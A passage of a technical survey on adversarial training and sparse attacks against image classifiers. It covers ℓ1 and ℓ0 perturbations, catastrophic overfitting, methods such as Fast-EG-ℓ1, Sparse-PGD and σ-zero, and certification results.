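In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) observed catastrophic overfitting even in a network with one convolutional layer and a few filters. They found that a single filter can make a network highly non-linear around an image. Their remedy, GradAlign, trains the network to keep its gradient pointing the same way throughout the allowed set. They also found that an earlier remedy, starting each attack from a random point, did not prevent the problem, and concluded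 that it helps mainly by making the perturbations smaller.

Attacks with several steps recompute the gradient at each one, so they can follow the curvature of the loss. Under ℓ∞, this is normally enough to avoid the collapse.

### Early signs under ℓ1

Tramèr and Boneh noticed in 2019 that training with SLIDE led to overfitting if every step changed the same share of the coordinates. They drew the share at random and used 20 steps. This seems to have worked, at least at their budget of about 7.8, since EAD was no stronger than SLIDE against their ℓ1-trained CIFAR-10 network.

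Other attempts were less successful. As Croce and Hein recount, Maini and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on ℓ1 PGD alone and found severe gradient masking, with less than 8% robust accuracy at a budget of 12. Liu and colleagues had a similar problem in a 2020 paper on defending against several kinds of perturbation. Their ℓ1-trained network looked fairly robust under ℓ1 PGD, but the Brendel-Bethge attack cut the measured accuracy by more than half.

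Both groups got their best ℓ1 results from networks trained on several norms together, which suggests that training against ℓ1 attacks isn't the only thing that matters. ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks change nearly every coordinate, so these networks were also trained on dense perturbations, which ℓ1 PGD rarely produces.

### Ten steps on 31 coordinates

Croce and Hein reproduced the failure and measured it with a stronger attack, 100 iterations of ℓ1-APGD. They trained a CIFAR-10 network for 30 epochs against ten steps of SLIDE, with a budget of 12 and 31 colour values changed per step. At first the network resisted both attacks. Around training iteration 4,000, its accuracy under ℓ1-APGD fell almost to zero, while SLIDE still failed on most images.

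The collapse occurred on the training images as well as the test images, so "overfitting" is a slightly misleading word for it. The network had adapted to one way of attacking the training images rather than memorising them.

Croce and Hein had no final explanation, but their working hypothesis was that ordinary ℓ1 PGD changes about the same number of values every time and so leaves much of the allowed set unexplored. This is plausible because, starting from the clean image, ten steps that each change 31 values can change at most 310 of the 3,072 colour values. The attack therefore can never change every value by 1/256, although that is also within the budget.

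Croce and Hein avoided the collapse by training with ten steps of ℓ1-APGD. They left out the enlarged starting budgets and began with steps on 5% of the coordinates (about 154) instead of 20%. In a ten-step run, the attack can change its support size after every step. The final network was a ResNet-18 with softplus units, a smooth alternative to ReLU, trained for 100 epochs.

This network led the 2021 comparison, with 60.3% accuracy under ℓ1-AutoAttack and 59.7% under the older attacks together. It also remained robust at budgets other than the one used in training, with accuracy of 70.6% at a budget of 8 and 50.6% at 16 under one run of ℓ1-APGD.

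A more direct check is to attack the network with SLIDE at several support sizes. If the network has learned to resist only one size, attacks at some other size should succeed.

| Coordinates changed per SLIDE step | Accuracy of the ℓ1-APGD-trained network |
|---|---|
| 3 | 74.5% |
| 9 | 70.1% |
| 31 | 66.6% |
| 92 | 64.4% |
| 307 | 65.7% |

None of them does. The denser steps are somewhat more effective than the default of 31, but the network has no obvious blind spot.

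### Too little variety, or too few coordinates?

Croce and Hein's hypothesis combines two distinct ideas. The training attack may need to vary how many coordinates it changes, or it may only need to change enough of them.

One of their experiments favours the second idea. When they raised SLIDE's support size from 31 to about 154 and kept it fixed, the overfitting disappeared, so a fixed support size was evidently not enough to cause it. Robust accuracy ended at only about 50%, which they attributed to the weaker training attack. Maini and colleagues' ℓ1 attack varies its support size between 5 and 20. If they trained the failed network with this attack, their result also favours the second idea, because varying the support size among very sparse steps did not prevent the failure.

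In *Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against ℓ1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue that existing training attacks are strongly biased towards sparse perturbations because they are a form of coordinate descent, in which each step moves only the K coordinates with the steepest slopes. The network then overfits to sparse perturbations and becomes vulnerable to relatively dense ones. Jiang and colleagues also conclude that ℓ1 training is more prone to catastrophic overfitting than ℓ2 or ℓ∞ training.

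A median filter shows how a defence can be this one-sided. It replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, which removes an isolated change however large it is. But if every pixel in the neighbourhood becomes slightly brighter, so does the median. A network that learned something similar could resist scattered changes of 0.5 and have no defence against small changes to whole regions. (This is only an illustration. Nobody has shown that the overfitted networks contain such filters.)

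Picking coordinates also makes the attack easy for the network to defeat. With K = 31, the step depends only on which 31 slopes are steepest and on their signs. The network can in principle defeat it by making 31 harmless coordinates the steepest, whatever the other 3,041 slopes are. Further steps help only if the gradient becomes more informative along the attack's path.

This account is incomplete because, under an ℓ1 limit, changing more coordinates means changing each one less. The step length that changes 31 coordinates by about 0.1 each changes 154 by only 0.02 each. Smaller changes are more likely to stay within the region where the gradient is accurate, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion thought smaller perturbations also explained why random starts helped under ℓ∞. The 154-coordinate attack may therefore have succeeded because it made smaller changes, because it changed more coordinates,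 or both.

### One step along the plain gradient

If choosing coordinates causes the trouble, the obvious remedy is not to choose them. Fast-EG-ℓ1, the training method of Jiang and colleagues, does this with a single attack step (EG stands for Euclidean geometry):

δ ← P(δ + α · g/‖g‖₂)

Here g is the gradient and P is the projection onto the ℓ1 ball. The step is the ordinary ℓ2 step, and only the projection depends on the ℓ1 norm. This combination avoids the jumps of the steepest ℓ1 step.

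Jiang and colleagues set the step length α to √ε, or 3.46 for a budget of 12. This is also the largest ℓ2 length that a valid perturbation with an ℓ1 norm of 12 can have. No coordinate can change by more than 1, so the square of each change is at most its absolute value, and the squares add up to at most 12.

They also project onto a ball of radius 24, twice the test budget of 12. Some arithmetic suggests why this might help. Suppose the components of the gradient at a CIFAR-10 image follow a normal distribution and the attack starts from the clean image. After the step, projecting onto the ball of radius 12 leaves about 430 coordinates changed. Projecting onto the ball of radius 24 subtracts less from each change and leaves about 770. Real gradients are usually less even, but a larger training budget still makes the perturbations denser as well as larger.

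Jiang and colleagues tried several training budgets on CIFAR-10, always testing at 12.

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 69.7% | 38.2% |
| 18 | 78.4% | 48.9% |
| 24 | 76.1% | 50.3% |
| 30 | 72.8% | 49.6% |
| 36 | 70.1% | 48.1% |

Clean accuracy falls as the training attack grows from 18 upwards, as is usual in adversarial training. The mildest attack, in the first row, is an exception. It gave the lowest accuracy on both clean and attacked images, so the training itself probably went badly. Plain gradient steps may not be enough without the larger budget.

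### What the speed costs

The main comparison uses CIFAR-10 with a budget of 12, CIFAR-100 with a budget of 6, and a 100-class version of ImageNet with a budget of 72. AutoPGD means training with the multi-step ℓ1-APGD, while the other methods use single-step attacks. FGSM-RS starts from a random point, and N-FGSM adds stronger noise and does not clip it. Accuracies are measured under AutoAttack, and training times are in hours.

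| Training method | CIFAR-10 | Hours | CIFAR-100 | Hours | ImageNet-100 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD | 55.8% | 2.58 | 42.2% | 2.58 | – | – |
| FGSM-RS | 36.3% | 0.76 | 33.2% | 0.71 | 36.6% | 22.1 |
| GradAlign | 36.4% | 1.52 | 33.2% | 1.52 | – | – |
| N-FGSM | 44.2% | 0.65 | 35.8% | 0.66 | 30.3% | 23.5 |
| NuAT | 48.4% | 1.01 | 36.5% | 1.05 | 45.8% | 29.2 |
| Fast-EG-ℓ1 | 50.3% | 0.67 | 38.0% | 0.67 | 46.7% | 22.1 |

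Fast-EG-ℓ1 was the most accurate of the single-step methods on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, training with it took about a quarter as long as training with AutoPGD, a multi-step attack, but robust accuracy was 5.5 points lower. It is a good choice for someone who has to train many networks.

GradAlign counteracts the curved loss surfaces behind catastrophic overfitting under ℓ∞, but under ℓ1 it did no better than FGSM-RS and took twice as long. Either the method does not transfer well to the much larger ℓ1 set, or the ℓ1 failure has a different cause.

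The closest competitor was NuAT, or nuclear-norm training, which Sriramanan and colleagues developed and in 2022 applied to ℓ1 attacks. NuAT changes the training loss, whereas Fast-EG-ℓ1 changes the attack step. For each batch of images, NuAT subtracts the network's outputs on the clean images from its outputs on the attacked ones, giving a matrix with one row per image and one column per class. It then adds the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, to the loss.

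Suppose a batch has two images and two classes. If the attack changes the outputs for both images by (1, 0), the matrix of changes has a nuclear norm of √2, or about 1.41. If it changes the outputs for one image by (1, 0) and for the other by (0, 1), the nuclear norm is 2, although the individual changes are just as large. The penalty is larger when the attack affects different images in different ways.

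NuAT's accuracy was 0.9 to 1.9 points below that of Fast-EG-ℓ1, and training took about 50% longer on the two CIFAR datasets and 32% longer on ImageNet-100. These differences are modest, so a single-step method can reach similar ℓ1 robustness either by smoothing the network's outputs or by making the attack denser.

### Concentrated gradients under ℓ∞

Mehouachi and Jabari's explanation of catastrophic overfitting also depends on how many coordinates matter, but in the gradient rather than the perturbation. Single-step training collapses readily under ℓ∞ but stays stable under ℓ2, so they trained networks with the steepest-ascent step for various values of p from 2 upwards. On CIFAR-10, values of 32 and above only delayed the collapse. Low values prevented it but left the networks less robust to ℓ∞ attacks.

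Their main measure is the participation ratio, or effective support, of the gradient instead of the perturbation. It determines the angle θ between the ℓ2 step, which follows the gradient, and the ℓ∞ step, which follows only its signs:

cos θ = √(participation ratio / d)

The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ steps point the same way if all the slopes have the same size. If the slopes follow a normal distribution, the participation ratio is about 64% of d and the angle between the steps is 37°. If only 31 of 3,072 coordinates account for nearly all of the gradient, the angle is 84°, and the ℓ∞ attack moves the other 3,041 coordinates by the full ε even though their slopes are close to zero.

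Mehouachi and Jabari found that the participation ratio fell sharply just as overfitting set in. The timing alone does not show which caused which, since a network whose loss surface has just become badly bent might well have more concentrated gradients as a result. Their better evidence is an intervention. Adaptive ℓp-FGSM, their training method, chooses p separately for each image and lowers it when the gradient is concentrated. The dual exponent is set by

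p* = 1 + (cos((1 − β)θ)/cos θ − 1)/ΔH

where β is the fraction by which the step should turn towards the gradient. ΔH, the entropy gap, compares two averages of the logarithms of the slopes' sizes, one weighted by size and one unweighted. It is zero when all the slopes are equally large. For normally distributed slopes ΔH is about 0.69, so β = 0.01 gives p of about 143 and β = 0.1 gives p of about 16.

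The method avoided the collapse in all of Mehouachi and Jabari's tests. On ImageNet at 6/255, it reached 19.79%, compared with 17.12% for N-FGSM and 0.08% for ordinary single-step training. At 2/255, where nothing had collapsed, it was slightly below ordinary single-step training (37.94% against 38.21%). On CIFAR-10 it came within half a point of the best single-step methods, with 49.62% under AutoAttack, but only after they added a noisy start and an extra consistency term. The method is meant to work without noise or regularisation, so the CIFAR-10 result supports it less than the ImageNet figures do.

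### The same explanation does not fit ℓ1

Both accounts involve a few dominant coordinates, but Mehouachi and Jabari do not claim that they describe one phenomenon. Their theory covers only p ≥ 2, and they leave values between 1 and 2 to future work. Extending their angle measure to sparse steps gives the opposite prediction. The table shows the cosine between the gradient and each of three attack steps on a CIFAR-10 image, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

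| Gradient | ℓ∞ step | SLIDE step, 31 coordinates | ℓ1 step, 1 coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All slopes equally large | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Normally distributed slopes | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| 31 equal slopes, the rest negligible | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.18 |

A gradient concentrated in a few coordinates makes a wide angle with the ℓ∞ step but a narrow one with the SLIDE step. If a wide angle between step and gradient causes catastrophic overfitting, then the risk in SLIDE training should grow as the gradient spreads over more coordinates.

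Under ℓ∞, multi-step attacks can exploit the weaknesses that a concentrated gradient creates, so training with these attacks should remove them. But under ℓ1, training with ten-step attacks was not enough when every step was sparse.

The remedy in both cases is to move the attack's step towards the ℓ2 step, which points along the gradient. Adaptive ℓp-FGSM starts near the ℓ∞ step and turns it towards the ℓ2 step, while Fast-EG-ℓ1 replaces the ℓ1 step with the ℓ2 step. A broader hypothesis would therefore be that single-norm training fails when the attack's step points far from the gradient, whichever way the norm pushes it. A simple test would be to track the gradient's participation ratio as SLIDE training collapses. A sharp fall at the onset, as under ℓ∞, would count against this hypothesis, because a lower ratio should bring SLIDE's step closer to the gradient.

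Training against ℓ0 attacks, which limit how many pixels may change, fails in a similar way. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training against ℓ0 Bounded Perturbations* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) traces this failure to single-step attacks that perturb the wrong locations.

### The best ℓ1 accuracy so far

Croce and Hein's robust accuracy of 60.3% from 2021 is still higher than the later CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 12. Jiang and colleagues' AutoPGD network reached 55.8%, and Jiang and Singh's large RAMP network, trained with extra data to resist attacks in several norms, reached 57.9%. ℓ1 has no public leaderboard, so a better network may exist without being widely known.

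The lead is also less certain than it looks. Croce and Hein tested on 1,000 images, which gives a sampling error of about three points either way. Their network and the AutoPGD network were trained with nominally the same attack but differ by 4.5 points, almost as much as the gap between AutoPGD and Fast-EG-ℓ1. The network's design, the length of training or the number of attack steps could explain the 4.5-point difference.

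Croce and Hein's network is only a ResNet-18. Moving from a ResNet-18 to a far larger network with extra data raised RAMP's ℓ1 accuracy by nearly ten points, so ℓ1-APGD training with the same resources might well pass 60.3%.

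## Limiting the number of changed pixels, 2019 to 2025

An ℓ1 budget limits the total change and only indirectly limits how many coordinates change. An ℓ0 attacker may change at most k coordinates or pixels but can give them any valid values. Because the ℓ1 ball is convex and the ℓ0 set is not, researchers often treat ℓ1 attacks as a manageable substitute for ℓ0 attacks. The substitute is exact for some linear problems but fairly loose for image classifiers.

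### How the two limits overlap

Each colour value lies between 0 and 1, so changing k of them produces a perturbation with an ℓ1 norm of at most k. But a perturbation with a small ℓ1 norm can still change many values. For example, changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 1/256 gives an ℓ1 norm of only 12.

Most ℓ0 tests count changed pixels, and each pixel has three colour values. A 20-pixel attack can therefore reach an ℓ1 norm of 60, five times the usual ℓ1 budget of 12. A network that withstands every ℓ1 perturbation within that budget also withstands any change to four pixels, but not necessarily every change to five.

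The two sets are more closely related if every coordinate can move by up to 1 in either direction. The weighted averages of k-sparse perturbations (those that change at most k coordinates) then make up the part of the ℓ1 ball of radius k where no coordinate moves by more than 1. Each corner of this region changes exactly k coordinates by 1, so it is k-sparse. A linear score is lowest at a corner, so an attacker limited to k-sparse perturbations can lower it as much as one who can use the whole region, by the sum of the k largest absolute weights.

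This equality can fail for networks because, as in the earlier example with two ReLU units, dividing the ℓ1 budget among more than k coordinates can do more harm. With real pixels, it can fail even for linear classifiers, because a pixel may have less room to move in one direction than in the other. Suppose two coordinates are both at 0.9, so that each can rise by only 0.1, and a linear score is their sum. Changing one of them raises the score by 0.1, while an ℓ1 budget of 1 is enough to raise both and gain 0.2. To describe the averages of sparse perturbations correctly, one has to divide each change by the room available in its direction and limit the sum of these fractions to k.

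### Why ordinary PGD gets stuck

There are about 5 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. Cinà, Villani and colleagues note in *σ-zero* (2024) that finding the smallest successful set of changes is NP-hard.

The projection onto the ℓ0 set is nevertheless easy to compute. Croce and Hein, in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019), clip every proposed pixel to the valid range and calculate how much smaller its squared distance to the proposed value is than the original pixel's. They keep the k clipped pixels with the largest reductions and restore the rest to their original values. If a step moves a grey pixel from 0.9 to 1.9, clipping it to 1 reduces the squared distance from 1 to 0.81, a reduction of 0.19. A pixel that moves from 0.5 to 1 has a reduction of 0.25, so it is chosen first even though its proposed change is half as large.

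The attack gets stuck because the projection restores all but the k most changed pixels. Suppose k is 1, the current perturbation is (0.8, 0), and each gradient step adds 0.3 to the second coordinate. The projection keeps the larger change and resets the smaller one to zero, so the attack returns to (0.8, 0) every time. Projecting onto the ℓ1 ball of radius 0.8 instead gives (0.65, 0.15) after the first step, and after three steps the second coordinate is larger than the first.

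PGD₀, the attack that Croce and Hein built on the ℓ0 projection, needs steps large enough for a new change to exceed an existing one in a single step. Zhong and Liu (2024) tested it in *Sparse-PGD* with steps that had an ℓ1 length of about 470, or 0.15 per colour value if spread evenly.

### CornerSearch: trying extreme colours

Croce and Hein's other attack, CornerSearch, avoids gradients and needs only the network's scores. It works in three stages:

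1. It replaces each pixel in turn with each of the eight extreme colours, in which every channel is 0 or 1. A CIFAR-10 image needs 8,192 trials.
2. For each wrong class, it ranks these one-pixel changes by how far they raise that class's score relative to the correct one. It also makes one ranking for any wrong class.
3. It combines k changes drawn at random from the top 100, favouring those near the top, and raises k until a combination succeeds or k reaches a limit.

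The random draws are independent, so a poor early choice cannot trap the search, and the network can process many candidates at once. The table shows the median number of pixels each attack changed on the first 1,000 test images. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks had the same basic design and no adversarial training.

| Attack | Uses gradients | MNIST, of 784 pixels | CIFAR-10, of 1,024 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
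| CornerSearch | No | 7 | 2 |
| Pointwise attack | No | 8 | 3 |
| SparseFool | Yes | 12 | 12 |
| Carlini and Wagner, ℓ0 | Yes | 44 | 11 |
| JSMA | Yes | 46 | 47 |

SparseFool is in effect an ℓ1 attack, because it uses the ℓ1 norm to avoid choosing directly which pixels to change. On CIFAR-10, it changed six times as many pixels as CornerSearch, so keeping the ℓ1 norm small was a poor way to minimize the number of changed pixels.

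CornerSearch is slow on large images. On a nine-class version of ImageNet with 50,176 pixels per image, it took about 55 times as long as SparseFool. It changed a median of 50 pixels, compared with 101 for SparseFool, but it failed on 6.7% of images, while SparseFool always succeeded.

Such changes are easy to see, so Croce and Hein also limited each pixel's change according to the variation among its neighbours, which prevents changes in flat areas and along horizontal or vertical edges. With 100 changed pixels, the PGD version of this attack reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 27.6%. CornerSearch without the added limit reduced the same network's accuracy to 2.2% with 10 changed pixels.

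### Separating where from how much

Sparse-RS, a later black-box attack by Croce and colleagues, uses random search. It keeps a set of k changed pixels, replaces some of them with other pixels set to random extreme colours, and accepts the swap if it improves the attack. This is effective but usually takes thousands of queries, which is too many for adversarial training.

Zhong and Liu's Sparse-PGD uses the gradient again. It writes the perturbation as δ = p ⊙ m, where p holds a possible change for every colour value, m is 1 for the pixels that may change and 0 for the others, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Like an ℓ∞ attack, it updates p with the signs of the gradient. To choose m, it keeps a continuous score for every pixel, adjusts the scores by gradient ascent and selects the k pixels with the highest scores. A pixel outside the current set can therefore build up its score over several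 steps instead of restarting from zero.

The attack has two versions. One updates p only at the selected pixels, which refines the current choice. The other updates p everywhere, so that pixels outside the set already have useful changes if the attack selects them later. If the selected set stays the same for three rounds without success, the attack draws new random scores.

Zhong and Liu added these parts one at a time and attacked a network trained with Fast-EG-ℓ1, allowing changes to 20 pixels. PGD₀ without restarts left 49.4% robust accuracy. Separating p from m weakened the attack, raising robust accuracy to 58.0%. Adding the continuous scores lowered it to 33.9%, and adding random restarts of the scores lowered it to 18.1%. The benefit therefore came from searching the locations better, rather than from the separation alone.

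### A smooth count of changed values

Cinà and colleagues take another route and search for the smallest successful perturbation, with no fixed k. Their attack, σ-zero, counts colour values rather than pixels and replaces the ℓ0 count with

Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

A change of 0.3 counts as 0.99 and a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09, so the sum is close to the true count when most changes are either large or zero. Unlike the ℓ0 count, the sum has a usable gradient.

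Unlike the ℓ1 norm, which pulls every non-zero change towards zero equally hard, the smooth count pulls hardest on changes of about 0.018. Its pull there is nearly 300 times as strong as at 0.3, so it removes small changes and mostly leaves large ones alone.

Gradient steps still leave many tiny changes, so after each step σ-zero sets every change below a threshold to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises slightly when the image fools the network and falls when it does not. The loss includes a term that disappears once the attack succeeds, leaving the smooth count to minimize. σ-zero therefore does not need the separate search over weights that made EAD slow. Cinà and colleagues compared σ-zero with 11 other sparse attacks on 18 networks and report higher success rates, fewer changed values and less computation.

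### ℓ1 training against pixel attacks

Zhong and Liu combined both versions of Sparse-PGD with Sparse-RS into Sparse-AutoAttack, an ensemble modelled on AutoAttack. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for attacks on 10, 15 and 20 pixels. The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 rows show the most robust of four published networks. Each ℓ0 entry comes from a network trained for that number of pixels.

| Training | 10 pixels | 15 pixels | 20 pixels |
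|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 25.0% | 13.0% | 6.7% |
| ℓ2 | 43.8% | 25.5% | 14.1% |
| ℓ1, with ℓ1-APGD | 45.9% | 29.0% | 16.9% |
| ℓ1, with Fast-EG-ℓ1 | 43.2% | 28.0% | 16.8% |
| ℓ0, with PGD₀ | 15.1% | 5.6% | 2.4% |
| ℓ0, with Sparse-PGD (sAT) | 57.4% | 37.6% | 36.2% |
| ℓ0, with Sparse-PGD and TRADES (sTRADES) | 71.6% | 63.7% | 61.7% |

TRADES trains on clean images and adds a penalty when the network's predictions change under attack.

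ℓ1 training gives the best protection of the methods not designed for pixel attacks, though its lead over ℓ2 is small. The ℓ2 network in the table is a much larger model, so the comparison probably understates the benefit of ℓ1 training. The steep fall from 10 to 20 pixels is unsurprising, since even 10 pixels can take an ℓ1 norm of 30.

PGD₀ training did worse than ℓ1 training, even though it uses perturbations that change a limited number of pixels. In 2019, Croce and Hein measured 46.0% accuracy for a PGD₀-trained network under CornerSearch at 10 pixels, compared with 2.2% for ordinary training. The 15.1% result comes from a different network design, but it suggests that PGD₀ training mostly protects against weak attacks.

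Conversely, a network that resists a few large changes may not resist an ℓ1 attack that slightly changes the whole image. In their main comparisons, Zhong and Liu test the ℓ0-trained networks only with sparse attacks, so those results don't show whether the resistance carries over to such ℓ1 attacks.

Even the ℓ0 accuracies overestimate robustness. The 20-pixel sTRADES network kept at least 81.7% accuracy under either version of Sparse-PGD but only 61.8% under Sparse-RS, a clear sign of gradient masking. Attacks on square patches reveal a larger overestimate. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the sAT network kept 61.2% accuracy when Sparse-AutoAttack could change any 200 pixels, but only 10.0% when the attack had to place its changes in two 10 × 10 patches.

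Zhong and Liu interpret this as weakness against a kind of perturbation the network had not met in training. But two such patches contain at most 200 pixels, so the attack that could change any 200 pixels could have made the same changes. Each test used 500 images, and on those in the patch test, the network's true accuracy against changes to any 200 pixels is at most 10.0%. The attack that could change any 200 pixels failed to find these perturbations, presumably because it had far more sets of pixels to search.

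Limiting the size of each change makes patches weaker, but not harmless. Zhong and Liu attacked an undefended network on the same ImageNet subset with a circular pattern covering 208 pixels. Accuracy was 44.2% when each colour value could change by up to 8/255, and 8.8% when it could change by up to 64/255. With a letter "A" covering 1,747 pixels, accuracy was 2.0% even at the 8/255 limit.

### One-step training and the rough loss surface

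Sparse-PGD training uses 20 attack steps per batch. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, reduced this to one step. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 against 20-pixel attacks then fell from 36.2% to 0.0% for sAT and from 61.7% to 31.0% for sTRADES.

The failed sAT network classified 77.5% of clean images correctly but 90.4% of those altered by the one-step attack. Under ℓ∞, overfitted networks often fail when the attacker shrinks the one-step perturbation. Shrinking it never brought this network's accuracy below 69.1%, although Sparse-AutoAttack fooled the network on every image. The one-step attack had chosen the wrong pixels, which changing the perturbation's size could not correct.

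Zhong and colleagues argue that a rough loss surface makes the overfitting worse. In adversarial training, a small change in the network's parameters θ can move the worst perturbation from δ₁ to a quite different δ₂. Their bound on the resulting change in the training gradient is

L_θθ·‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + L_θx·‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ + 4L_θ

where the L factors describe how smoothly the network responds to changes in its parameters and input. The first term vanishes as θ₂ approaches θ₁, but the second need not, and it grows with the distance between the two perturbations. The table gives the largest possible distances at the budgets used for CIFAR-10 training.

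| Training budget | Largest ℓ1 distance | Largest ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, 120 pixels (360 colour values) | 720 | 26.8 |
| ℓ1, 24 | 48 | 6.9 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 55 | 1 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 193 | 3.5 |

Two ℓ0 perturbations can change entirely different pixels by the full amount, which is why their distance is so large. (The paper gives 24 and 1 for the ℓ1 and ℓ2 entries in the first column. Both are too small, but ℓ0 has the largest distance either way.)

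Measurements also suggest that the loss is rougher for ℓ0 attacks than for ℓ1 attacks. Zhong and colleagues compared the training gradients produced by one-step and many-step attacks. The average distance between them was 15.8 for ℓ0 and 0.00091 for ℓ1, even though the ℓ0 attacker could change only one pixel. The size of the allowed perturbations does not explain this gap, because two one-pixel perturbations are at most 6 apart in ℓ1 distance, while two perturbations within the ℓ1 bound can be 48 apart. However, the ℓ0 network came from the one-step training that fails, while the ℓ1 network came from a method that works, so overfitting could have caused some of the roughness.

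Their remedy, Fast-LS-ℓ0, smooths the training loss in two ways. Soft labels replace the single correct class with a set of probabilities, here a running average of the network's earlier predictions. A trade-off loss combines the loss on clean images with the loss on attacked images, which reduces the jumps caused by the latter. The method also adds random noise to the training images.

| One-step training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy at 20 pixels |
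|---|---|
| sAT | 0.0% |
| sAT with trade-off loss | 2.6% |
| sAT with soft labels | 29.3% |
| sTRADES | 31.0% |
| sTRADES with soft labels | 61.4% |
| sTRADES with soft labels and noise (Fast-LS-ℓ0) | 63.0% |

Training took 50 minutes. A 20-step version with the same additions took 5 hours 22 minutes and reached 65.5%. Clean accuracy was 82.5%, about seven points below that of the original 20-step sTRADES network. All these results rely on Sparse-AutoAttack, so they may be too high for the same reason as the earlier ones.

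The remedy clearly works against this test, but smoothness may not fully explain why. The theorem behind soft labels applies to any labels that give every class a nonzero probability. Ordinary label smoothing does this with fixed probabilities and still ended at 0.0%, so the network's own predictions evidently help in some way that fixed soft labels don't.

### How few changes are enough?

In *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples with Small Hamming Distance*, Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) argued that a ReLU network with m classes should usually have adversarial examples that change only about m coordinates. Within a linear region of the network, the m class scores are linear functions of the input. An attacker who can freely change the values of m coordinates has m unknowns for m equations, and so can normally set the scores to any values. The full argument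 also covers the borders between regions.

The solution may need changes larger than the range of valid pixel values allows. CornerSearch's medians of 7 pixels on MNIST and 2 on CIFAR-10 fit the estimate for ten classes. Its median of 50 pixels on the nine-class ImageNet task is well above the estimate, though a better attack might need to change fewer pixels.

For simpler data, a classifier can neutralise sparse attacks almost completely. *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2021) studies two classes whose features are normally distributed around opposite means. Its classifier discards fragile features, multiplies the others by weights, drops the k largest and k smallest products, and adds up the rest.

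The earlier task with 10,000 weak features, whose sum averages 200 in the direction of the correct label, shows why this helps. An attacker who can give ten features any value can also give the plain sum any value. The trimmed sum moves by at most about 80, because the classifier drops values far outside the normal range. When all features are equally informative, the critical number of changes is around √d, which is 100 here. Far fewer changes have almost no effect in high dimensions, and far more can make the classifier useless.

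### Proving that no few pixels suffice

An exact check has to cover every possible set of pixels, and an MNIST image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five. Shapira and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning Robustness Verification for Few-Pixel Attacks*, reduced the work by checking larger sets. If no change to a given set of 50 pixels alters the classifier's answer, then no change to any five of them does either. Their verifier, Calzone, covers the image with such sets and splits those it cannot verify. It handled changes to up to five pixels, and the hardest cases took hours.

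Randomised ablation, which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2019, scales to larger networks. It runs the network on many copies of an image, each with all but s randomly chosen pixels hidden, and takes a vote among the outputs. A change to k pixels can affect only the copies that show at least one of them. With s = 50 on a CIFAR-10 image, changing eight pixels can affect about 33% of the copies, so it cannot change the answer if the winning class has more than 83% of the votes.

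This certificate does not depend on how much each pixel changes, whereas the ℓ1 certificates from uniform noise depend on the total change. Levine and Feizi certified at least half of MNIST images against changes to eight pixels. Certifying CIFAR-10 images against the 20-pixel attacks used on them is much harder, because even a unanimous vote certifies an image only if each copy shows at most 34 of the 1,024 pixels.

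## Whether ℓ1 attacks need large changes to single coordinates, 2026

In October 2026, Shirian and colleagues added a per-coordinate cap to the usual ℓ1 budget to find out how much of an ℓ1 attack's success depends on large changes to a few coordinates. The cap limits how far each coordinate may move but not how many may change, the reverse of an ℓ0 limit. In February, Duhme and colleagues had studied a related question by gradually raising p from 1 to 2, which penalizes large changes more heavily without forbidding them.

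### A budget and a cap together

With a budget B and a cap c, the absolute changes may add up to at most B, and no single coordinate may change by more than c. The image box still applies, so a cap of 1 has no effect. To spend the whole budget, an attacker has to change at least B/c coordinates. For a CIFAR-10 image and a budget of 4, the minimum rises quickly as the cap tightens:

| Cap | Fewest coordinates that can use a budget of 4 | Share of all 3,072 |
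|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.1% |
| 16/255 | 64 | 2.1% |
| 2/255 | 510 | 16.6% |

The budget still matters at the tightest cap, because changing every coordinate by 2/255 would cost about 24.

A rough calculation shows why a cap might not weaken the attack much. If the loss is linear, the best capped step moves the B/c steepest coordinates by c each, which raises the loss by B times their average slope. Suppose the slopes follow a normal distribution and the limits on pixel values don't restrict the step. The 64 steepest slopes are then on average about three quarters as steep as the top four, and the 510 steepest just over half as steep. A cap of 2/255 therefore cuts the largest possible change by a factor of more than 100 but reduces the gain in loss by less than half. Real gradients are usually less even, so a cap reduces the gain more.

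The attack also needs a projection that respects the cap. Croce and Hein's exact projection, a soft threshold followed by a limit, still works with tighter limits:

zᵢ = sign(vᵢ) · min(max(|vᵢ| − λ, 0), γᵢ)

Here vᵢ is the proposed change, γᵢ is now the smaller of the cap and the distance to the edge of the image box, and λ again brings the total within the budget.

In the first section's example, the ordinary ℓ1 projection turned changes of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 into 0.7, 0.3 and 0 for a budget of 1. With a cap of 0.5, λ is only 0.05, and the result is 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05. The cap limits the largest change, which leaves more of the budget for the other two.

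Shirian and colleagues put this projection into ℓ1-APGD, SLIDE and FMN and left the rest of each attack unchanged. They ran each attack for 100 steps at six caps from 64/255 down to 2/255, and once in its original form without a cap.

### Eighteen tests on ordinary networks

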